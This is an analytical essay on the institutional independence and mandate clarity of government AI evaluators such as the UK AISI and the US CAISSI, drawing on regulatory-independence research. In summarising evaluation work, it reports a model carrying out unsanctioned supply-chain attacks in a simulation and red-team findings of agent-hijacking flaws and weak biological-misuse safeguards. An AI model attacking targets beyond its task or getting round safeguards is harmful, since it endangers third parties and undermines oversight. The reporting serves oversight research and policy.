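# Institutional independence and mandate clarity for government bodies that evaluate AI models

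## What government AI evaluators do and where they sit

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Most of these are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Britain founded the first such body in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a register of AI policies, lists similar bodies that followed in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now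 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Why governments test models themselves

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), gave four reasons for a public body to test AI models that companies already test themselves. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Companies could not answer some questions at all, because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Finally, a government that did not understand the technology could not make good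 policy for it. The paper gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

These arguments support different kinds of organisation. If testing requires secrets that only the state holds, the evaluator belongs inside government, close to the security services. But if the evaluator is needed because nobody can check a company's claims about its own product, outsiders must be able to trust its findings, and being close to ministers does not help with that.

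The paper also states that AISI "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The UK government admitted that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities and might fail to show that safeguards work, but still expected them to serve as an early warning.

### How an evaluation works

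A tester first needs access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so a tester needs their consent. Both AISI and CAISI have voluntary agreements under which developers hand over models before releasing them to the public. This pre-deployment testing gives a developer the chance to fix a flaw, or hold the model back, before anyone has used it to do harm.

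Testers often receive a different version of a model from the one customers will use. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor the conversation and block dangerous exchanges that the model doesn't refuse. A test with these safeguards on would measure the model and its protections together. Developers therefore frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American measurement agency that houses the centre.

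Tests differ according to what the evaluator wants to know. Some measure capability, meaning what a model can do. A recent example is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI). It used Zero Energy, a "cyber range", which is a simulated company network for practising attacks. AISI had planted a route into its earlier ranges. This one had no planted route, and its designers had put the network through a security review, so a model had to find its own way through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing charges, while the median run took about 15 hours and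 cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI treats such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better-prepared attacker might get more out of it. But the result also overstates the danger to the public, because AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, as the Turkish news site TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The test showed what the model could do without safeguards, which matters a good deal if someone steals the model or finds a way around its protections.

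Other tests look at propensity, or what a model does without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it an ordinary cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how a tool named Petri used other language models to simulate the entire scenario, so that no action reached a real computer. The testers turned off the classifiers that would normally block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them. It carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

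In a third kind of test, called red-teaming, the evaluator attacks a model's safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised two cases from OpenAI's work with the evaluators. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker control the session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI shipped fixes within one business day. AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it access that no customer has, including variants of the model that do not refuse requests and the written reasoning of the program that monitors for danger. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products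 and retrained its classifiers in response.

The tester and the company use findings of this last sort in private. Other findings go to ministers. The Prime Minister had the Zero Energy results before he spoke in public about AI on a Monday at the end of November, as TRT Haber reported, and AISI published them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI had put the model on sale. The public gets results last, and sometimes not at all. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). AISI publishes a great deal, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced a public overview of two years of its testing. But AISI's founding paper promised only to share results "as appropriate",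 which leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

### Evaluating, standard-setting, regulating and advising

Measuring a model is a different job from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided. An evaluator's job ends once it has reported this accurately. A standards body would specify how to run such tests so that different laboratories get comparable results. A regulator could block the model's release until the developer had dealt with the problem, and punish a developer that released it anyway. An adviser would tell ministers what the finding means for them, for instance that old government systems need to come offline.

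British politicians have recently tried to separate these jobs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, counts ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of definitions of acceptable risk and of any power to halt a deployment. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the division of labour the committee wants. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. That regulator does not yet exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, had made a similar complaint in July. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap,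 says top research group* (2026), the institute said that AISI has first-rate technical staff but that its testing is not connected to regulatory action.

In practice AISI has taken on three of the four jobs. It evaluates models and briefs the Prime Minister, and International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI will also propose international technical standards for the G20 to discuss.

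NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an even wider set of tasks for CAISSI. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It helps industry develop voluntary standards, and its draft guide on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It also advises other parts of government. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 agreement to help federal agencies assess AI tools before they use them, with the stated aim of faster adoption as well as better security. Two further tasks fit none of the four jobs. CAISSI is industry's primary point of contact in the US government, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"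 of American technology. The second task is advocacy, which gives an evaluator a reason to prefer some test results to others.

There are sound reasons to combine testing with setting standards and advising ministers. People who run tests know which standards are workable, and ministers want advice from those who have seen the models. But a voluntary standard succeeds when companies adopt it, so the body that writes it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The same body also has to evaluate those companies' models accurately, even when the results are unwelcome.

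### The main bodies in December 2026

The British government's website places the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, although AISI's own site still names the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has no statutory basis. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In October 2026 the AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the article also mentions a letter from the previous month in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1.

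CAISSI is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce, and the commerce secretary assigns its tasks. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. An executive order later that year gave the government another way to access new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a preview for the US government before any other "trusted partner" gets access. The arrangement covers models above a classified threshold and is also voluntary.

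The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and also has regulatory duties. Under Article 92 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Source of access to models | Power to compel access |
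|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Ministerial decision, no statute | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| US CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Direction of the commerce secretary, no statute of its own | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary government preview | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Requests to providers under the Act | Yes, with fines for refusal |

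A body can have a legal right to see a model without being a capable tester, and some national institutes have run few or no tests in joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the roles of ten institutes in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises. South Korea, France and the EU AI Office ran tests in the last one, and the paper uses the AI Office as its example of a body that runs tests designed by others. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada translated and annotated test material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which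 the leading institutes then ran and scored with their own tools. The public records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or had no alternative.

### Parents with other goals

Each body in the table answers to a parent department, the ministry or central office that houses, funds or directs it, and each parent has goals for AI besides honest test results. In 2023, when ministers turned an earlier taskforce into AISI, they left the promotion of AI in the public sector to separate policy teams in the same department. Under the changes described in the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI all move into the Cabinet Office, beside a new taskforce that is to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. The Department of Commerce exists to advance American business. Such goals become competing objectives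 whenever an honest evaluation could hinder them, for example by reporting a dangerous flaw in a national champion's new model. A parent with these goals may blur what the evaluator looks for and reports, including which models and risks it picks, where it sets its thresholds, and which findings it publishes. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever supplies the evaluator's resources, which includes a parent department that provides money and staff. AISI's founding paper made a narrower promise of evaluations free of "commercial pressures". Distance from political leaders is not an obvious good, either. The White House recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. In an Associated Press story that ABC News republished, critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others argue that it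 could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

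## What independence means for a public body

Calling a public body independent is not very informative unless it is clear whom the body is independent from and in which decisions. For example, an AI evaluator can have no obligations to the companies it tests but still take orders from a minister, or it can choose all its own tests but need permission to publish the results.

The OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence*, a guide for regulators, compares them to referees, whose behaviour must be "objective, impartial, consistent and free from conflict of interest". This is a usable working definition, but it sets a standard of conduct, which no legal status can guarantee. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a study of European regulators, gives a narrower definition that is easier to test. An agency is politically independent to the degree that it takes its day-to-day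 decisions without threats or inducements from politicians, and without considering what politicians would prefer. The last condition matters a good deal for an evaluator, because a tester who knows that the minister would dislike a result may drop the test without being told to.

### From whom, and in what

The OECD says undue influence on a regulator can come from industry, government, politicians or outside interest groups. For an AI evaluator, it helps to distinguish ministers from the head of government, because they may want different things from AI, and the evaluator can escape the influence of one by moving closer to the other. Foreign governments can also have influence. The US government has arranged to see the strongest American models first, so a British evaluator could be independent of its own ministers and still have to wait for a decision in the United States.

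A public body's independence can depend on its appointments, money and staff. Whoever can dismiss its director has influence without giving an instruction, and whoever sets its budget each year has a yearly chance to show displeasure. The OECD surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016). *Are regulators the new men in black?*, published in Risk & Regulation, reports that 88% of those funded by the executive received their money one year at a time. More than half of the regulators placed no limits on where their professional staff worked before or afterwards.

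An evaluator also needs to choose its own tests and control publication. In this respect, public auditors are a closer parallel than regulators, because auditors examine and report while others decide what to do. The international standard for national audit offices is the Mexico Declaration of 2007, reproduced in OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026). The declaration's eight principles include full discretion in carrying out audits, unrestricted access to information, and the freedom to decide what a report contains and when to publish it.

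### Measuring formal independence

Formal independence means the protections written in law. Economists first measured it for central banks, by going through their statutes. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, did the same for 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, in seven fields from telecommunications to food safety. His index runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of five dimensions with equal weight:

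- the status of the agency's head (six questions)
- the status of its board members (the same six questions)
- its relationship with government and parliament (four questions)
- its financial and organisational autonomy (four questions)
- its regulatory powers (one question)

Each possible answer has a fixed score. For example, a term of more than eight years for the head scores 1.00, a five-year term scores 0.60, and no fixed term scores 0. For dismissal, the score is 1.00 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no provision on dismissal, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will.

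Two hypothetical AI evaluators illustrate the scoring. The Commission has its own statute and a board. The Unit is a team inside a ministry and has no board, which scores 0. Both bodies test AI models and report on them, and neither can give orders to a company.

| Question | Commission | Score | Unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head: term of office | 7 years | 0.80 | No fixed term | 0.00 |
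| Head: who appoints | Parliament and government together | 0.75 | One minister | 0.00 |
| Head: dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 | At the minister's discretion | 0.00 |
| Head: other government posts | Not allowed | 1.00 | No rule | 0.00 |
| Head: reappointment | Not allowed | 1.00 | No limit | 0.00 |
| Head: independence a formal requirement | Yes | 1.00 | No | 0.00 |
| Board: term of office | 5 years | 0.60 | No board | 0.00 |
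| Board: who appoints | Parliament and government together | 0.75 | No board | 0.00 |
| Board: dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 | No board | 0.00 |
| Board: other government posts | Not allowed | 1.00 | No board | 0.00 |
| Board: reappointment | Once | 0.50 | No board | 0.00 |
| Board: independence a formal requirement | Yes | 1.00 | No board | 0.00 |
| Independence stated in law | Yes | 1.00 | No | 0.00 |
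| Duties to government | Annual report, for information | 0.67 | Fully accountable | 0.00 |
| Duties to parliament | Annual report, for information | 0.67 | None | 1.00 |
| Who can overturn its decisions | Only a court | 1.00 | The government, unconditionally | 0.00 |
| Source of budget | Government | 0.00 | Government | 0.00 |
| Control of budget | Audit office | 0.67 | Government | 0.00 |
| Internal organisation | Commission decides | 1.00 | Unit and ministry decide | 0.50 |
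| Hiring and firing | Commission decides | 1.00 | Unit and ministry decide | 0.50 |
| Regulatory powers | Advice only | 0.00 | Advice only | 0.00 |

The next step is to average the answers within each dimension. The six scores for the Commission's head add up to 5.22, and dividing by six gives 0.87. Its board gets 4.52 ÷ 6 = 0.75, its relationship with government and parliament 3.34 ÷ 4 = 0.84, its finances and organisation 2.67 ÷ 4 = 0.67, and its powers 0. The index is the average of these five numbers:

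(0.87 + 0.75 + 0.84 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.63

The Unit gets nothing for its head, board or powers. It earns 1.00 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for its relationship with government and parliament, and the same for finances and organisation:

(0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.10

The mean score in Gilardi's sample was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of his cases scored 0 because a ministry, rather than a separate authority, regulated the field. The Unit would also score 0 under that convention.

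The arithmetic also shows some problems with using the index for evaluators. The Commission loses a fifth of the available marks because it can't regulate, although lacking power over companies does not make its findings less independent. If it were the sole regulator, it would score 0.83, level with the top of Gilardi's sample. The Unit gets half of its small score for having no obligations to parliament, which is a questionable reason to award marks. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, tested the usual questions on data from 175 agencies. They dropped four of Gilardi's items from their own measure, including duties to parliament and exclusive powers, because the items either had little to do with the underlying trait or had answers in a doubtful order.

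Another problem is that the index measures only independence from politicians. If the Commission were funded entirely by fees from AI companies, its score would rise to 0.68, even though it would then depend on the firms it tests. None of the index's questions cover the choice of tests or publication, so a body could score high even if a minister could veto every report.

Still, Gilardi's data help explain why a government would give up control at all. He starts from the difficulty governments have in making believable promises. A government that wants private investment in telephone networks may promise stable rules, but once companies have laid their cables, it is tempted to change the rules. Investors foresee this and stay away. Giving an agency outside ministers' direct control responsibility for the rules makes the promise easier to believe. Consistent with this, regulators of telecommunications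 and electricity were about twice as independent, on average, as those for food safety, medicines and the environment. A government that promises honest AI evaluations has a similar problem. It may regret the promise when a national company's model does badly, and outsiders who expect this will discount any reassuring result. Gilardi did not test whether delegation makes governments more credible.

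### Why law and practice come apart

De facto independence is how far a body decides its own work and findings in practice. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared it with formal independence in 16 West European regulators. He considered a regulator independent in practice if it forms its own preferences and can act on them without restriction from politicians or the regulated industry. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, list the indicators, which include how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with either, who influences its budget, and whether its appointees belong to political parties.

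Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each case belongs to a category such as "independent in practice" and then tests which conditions are necessary or sufficient for that outcome. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the reverse held for Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator. When Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a straight line to the 16 cases, formal independence accounted for only 5% of the variation in independence from politicians. The slope was positive (0.37) but smaller than its standard error (0.43). An analysis of so few agencies could easily miss a modest effect of the law.

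Hanretty and Koop had 87 agencies in 17 countries, too many to study each one closely, so they used the careers of 321 chief executives to estimate how independent the agencies were in practice. They calculated how often a change of government led to a new chief executive within six months and how quickly chief executives turned over in general, treating frequent changes as a sign of political control. They then combined the two measures and related the result to formal independence, allowing for differences between countries.

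Formal independence alone had almost no correlation with the measure of actual independence (0.03). A link appeared once Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning actors such as coalition partners whose agreement a government needs before it can act. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence then raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. The result for formal independence is a little fragile, since it lost statistical significance when they extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months.

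These findings are more compatible than they first appear. A statute can make independence in practice more likely without guaranteeing it, and in a sample of 16 many other factors will affect the result. Politicians can also legally get around a statute. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the head of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he clashed with ministers over his measures against formerly state-owned utilities. A body can also be more independent in practice than in law, because ministers in Commonwealth countries often hold broad legal powers that, by custom, they seldom use.

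Politicians can also influence an agency less visibly, by appointing an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who can no longer give an agency orders compensate by appointing people who will do what they want without being told. This complicates the measure that Hanretty and Koop used, because career data alone can't distinguish a loyalist who serves a full term from a secure and independent chief executive.

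Audit offices have also lost independence, even where the law protects them. In a survey of 166 national audit offices cited by OECD/IDI, 44% reported timely and free access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017, and 14% had no freedom to publish. In a smaller survey of 50 offices, 58% of the factors that respondents named as strengthening their independence were informal, such as reputation and working relationships. AI evaluators have had little time to build a reputation that would deter interference, so they need legal protection more than older audit offices do.

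### Hard cases

If an evaluator may run any test it likes but a minister decides which results the public sees, the evaluator is independent in its choice of tests but not in publication. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its research, whoever made it, shows that control over publication is a practical concern. This control is likely to affect the choice of tests too, because staff have less reason to run a test if they expect the result to go unpublished. A minister who releases only the reassuring results can also mislead the public, even if every result is honestly reported.

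Some results, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret, but it matters who withholds them and on what grounds. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule for AI companies' records of major decisions that would also suit evaluators. The public would always learn that a record exists, and the company could withhold details only for a stated reason and period. An evaluator following this rule would list every test it had run, including the secret ones, so that outsiders could at least see when a result was missing.

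A body that is independent of ministers can still depend on companies. Adan and colleagues separate authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. Across the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, control of the design alone never brought more than partial independence. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a company's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. Companies can also withdraw voluntary access to their models. Even without a threat, an evaluator who wants to see a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

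Gilardi and Maggetti note that independence from politicians and independence from industry affect each other, and that an agency can't serve both. This matters for proposals to take evaluators out of their departments. An evaluator that left its ministry without gaining a legal right to see models would be more independent of ministers, but perhaps less independent overall, because it might rely even more on developers once it lost the political backing that had helped it get access.

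The hardest case is a body that moves closer to the head of government, as AISI did when it joined the Cabinet Office, and as CAISI partly did when its staff began reporting informally to the White House. Gilardi's index would not register this move, because it scores a unit the same whichever minister the unit answers to, but the practical effect may be large. The evaluator gains influence because its findings reach the person who can act on them and other departments have to take it seriously. It may also be less insulated from political pressure, because that person needs to win elections and keep allies, and will be embarrassed by some of the findings.

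A public body can influence government while keeping its distance from it. Gilardi and Maggetti describe two Swiss regulators, for banking and for competition, that shaped new laws in their fields partly because they were independent in practice. Swiss members of parliament are part-time and short of staff, so they needed the regulators' knowledge, and they had reason to consult the regulators early to avoid trouble when the law came into force. But those regulators had powers of their own. An evaluator that can only report has no comparable way of making itself heard, so it is likely to face a sharper trade-off between influence and distance. A legal duty on ministers to respond publicly to its findings would ease the trade-off, because the evaluator would get a hearing without having to be close to the Prime Minister.

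### Neutrality, expertise and accountability

Independence differs from neutrality, which means having no stake or leaning in the matter. On Maggetti's account, an independent body has preferences of its own and acts on them. An evaluator could be free of outside pressure and still be biased if its staff all came from AI companies, or all from groups that campaign against them.

Independence also does not give a public body expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits AISI with first-rate technical staff, although no statute protects the body. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent in law and in practice, yet it took public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

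Confusing independence with unaccountability is harmful because it gives politicians a respectable reason to interfere. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. An independent evaluator can meet all three. A parliamentary committee could read its methods, question its director in public, and seek the director's removal for careless work, but it could not ask for a different result. Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, in *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*, accordingly measure independence and accountability separately in their survey of 149 regulators in 42 countries.

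### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

This kind of accountability does not fully answer the democratic objection. Voters choose politicians, who direct officials, and Ennser-Jedenastik points out that formal independence weakens that chain. A skilled tester has no more authority than anyone else on questions of values, such as how much danger from cyberattacks a country should accept in return for better software. If an independent body sets that limit and the public disagrees, it cannot vote out the people responsible.

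An evaluator finds facts and need not set limits. Research on central banks, summarised by Gilardi and Maggetti, distinguishes the freedom to choose policy goals from the freedom to choose policy instruments. An evaluator needs only the freedom to choose instruments. Elected politicians can decide which risks matter and how much of each is tolerable, while the evaluator decides how to measure them and reports what it finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish the ability to check an AI system from the authority to stop it. The Commons committee's plan rests on the same idea, since it leaves decisions about acceptable risk to ministers and technical evidence to AISI.

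The weak point in the reply is that measurement also involves value judgments. Testers choose how much computing time to give a model, whether to switch off its safeguards, and how many successes in how many attempts count as an ability. A team that spends its year on cyberattacks has decided, in effect, that manipulation or fraud can wait. Much of this becomes visible if ministers publish their priority risks in advance and testers report how the results change under different assumptions. The problem is harder where politicians set no limit, as in Britain, because companies and journalists will then treat the evaluator's own threshold as the limit, whether or not the evaluator sits inside a ministry. That is a reason for ministers to set the limit themselves, but not to control the measurement.

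## What a clear mandate is and how competing goals blur it

Ministers can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave measurement to an evaluator, but only if the evaluator knows what to measure and why. Its mandate should specify both. A mandate is the set of tasks and goals that a law, ministerial decision or charter gives a public body. It is clear to the extent that it specifies what the body is for, which goal comes first and how to judge success.

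### Four kinds of goal ambiguity

Researchers in public administration usually study the lack of clarity, which they call goal ambiguity. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, distinguished four kinds, all of which can affect an AI evaluator:

- Mission comprehension ambiguity is doubt about what the mission means. AISI's original mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that covers mass unemployment as well as cyberattacks.
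- Directive goal ambiguity is doubt about how to turn the mission into instructions. Staff who accept the mission still need to know whether to test one model for ten weeks or ten models for a week each.
- Evaluative goal ambiguity is doubt about how to measure success. Nobody can count the surprises that a good evaluator prevented.
- Priority goal ambiguity is doubt about which goal comes first. The US evaluator tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign regulation, so its staff need to know which task wins if the two conflict.

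Chun and Rainey scored federal agencies using the plans and reports that agencies send to Congress under a 1993 law on government performance, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of American regulators that also have other functions. Chun and Rainey found that every kind of ambiguity except the first was related to the competing demands on an agency, the complexity of its policy problem and whether it was a regulator.

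In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) compared agencies' goal ambiguity with employees' survey responses on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more directive ambiguity (about how to act) or evaluative ambiguity (about how to measure success) did worse on all four measures, after controls for many other factors. Priority ambiguity (about which goal comes first) was associated with lower managerial effectiveness. Its link with poor performance was therefore less consistent than that of the other two kinds, although it is the kind that a conflicted parent department creates most directly.

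This evidence has limits. Employees who find their agency's goals confusing may also rate its productivity low, and a failing agency has a motive to write vague goals. Later researchers have mostly accepted the link. *Navigating ambiguity in crisis* (Jeong and Song, 2025) treats it as established, though *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (Jung, 2014) pointed out that few people had tested it on individual programmes. Ambiguity can also be useful. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews both its good and bad effects. An evaluator, for example, may have to keep some details vague to stop developers from training models to pass its tests.

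### Clear does not mean narrow or public

A mandate can be broad and still clear. The US National Park Service has to conserve natural resources and let visitors enjoy them, and the law puts conservation first by allowing only enjoyment that leaves the parks unimpaired. Ranking the goals removes one kind of ambiguity but leaves others. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), an article on agencies with several goals, observes that the Park Service still has to decide how much tourism is too much.

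A narrow mandate can also be unclear. An evaluator whose only task is to "test advanced AI for safety" has no competing goals, but its staff could still disagree about which models count as advanced and what counts as unsafe.

A clear mandate is also different from published evaluation criteria, which are the questions, thresholds and methods an evaluator uses to judge a model. An evaluator could publish every threshold it uses without outsiders knowing whether it chose them to protect the public or to help exports. But a body with a clear mandate may have good reasons to keep a test for biological weapons secret. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders check whether they fit the mandate, but only if the mandate is clear.

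### The argument for separating the evaluator from its parent

The case for moving an evaluator out of its parent department rests on five premises:

1. The parent has a competing objective.
2. The objective reaches the evaluator through its budget, its appointments and its agenda.
3. Staff put their effort into whichever goal brings rewards.
4. The parent and the evaluator leave the criteria vague, so that they can claim to be meeting both goals.
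5. Separation removes the pressure.

If all five premises are true, an independent evaluator should have clearer criteria, and its choices of task, method and publication should serve the same goal over time. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

Showing that the parent has other goals proves little. Biber points out that every federal agency has several, if only because laws on freedom of information and environmental protection apply to all of them. Competing goals matter when they pull staff in opposite directions. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a later article, locates the problem in agencies whose staff have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. The US Social Security Administration had this problem. Carrigan recounts that its staff saw themselves as advocates for the people who received benefits, and that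 the agency nearly broke down when it also had to judge whether people qualified for disability payments.

By this test, an AI evaluator has a conflict when its parent agency promotes the companies whose models it examines. The Commerce Department has no commercial reason to soften a report on a Chinese model, and may even welcome a harsh one. The conflict therefore affects some evaluations more than others, and can bias them in either direction.

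American politicians also have real ways to influence agencies, according to Biber. Congress can call agency heads to unpleasant hearings, change agencies' budgets or take away part of their work, and the President can block their plans and remove political appointees. But these tools are blunt and take up politicians' time, and civil service rules make it hard to reward or punish individual officials. A minister who controls an evaluator's budget can influence the evaluator but may not have done so.

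### Where the effort goes

The premise about effort has the best-developed theory behind it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides effort between several tasks for a principal who can reward only what can be measured. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the case of an AI evaluator, the agent is the evaluator's staff, the principal is the parent department, and the rewards include budgets, promotions and access to ministers as well as pay.

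A small example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how this works. Let *a* be the effort that the staff put into rigour, for instance by running longer tests, and *b* the effort they put into promotion, for instance by helping AI companies find customers. Neither can be less than zero. The cost of effort to the staff is:

C = (a² + b²)/2 + ab/2

The term ab/2 makes the two tasks substitutes, because the more staff do of one, the more costly it becomes to do the other. Each unit of rigour brings a reward of 1 and each unit of promotion brings a reward of *p*. The staff choose *a* and *b* to get the largest possible value of a + pb − C. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent who does some of both tasks raises effort on each until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns. Here that gives two equations:

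- for rigour, 1 = a + b/2
- for promotion, p = b + a/2

The first equation says that a = 1 − b/2. Putting this into the second gives p = 3b/4 + 1/2, and so:

b = (4p − 2)/3 and a = (4 − 2p)/3

| Reward for promotion (*p*) | Rigour (*a*) | Promotion (*b*) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

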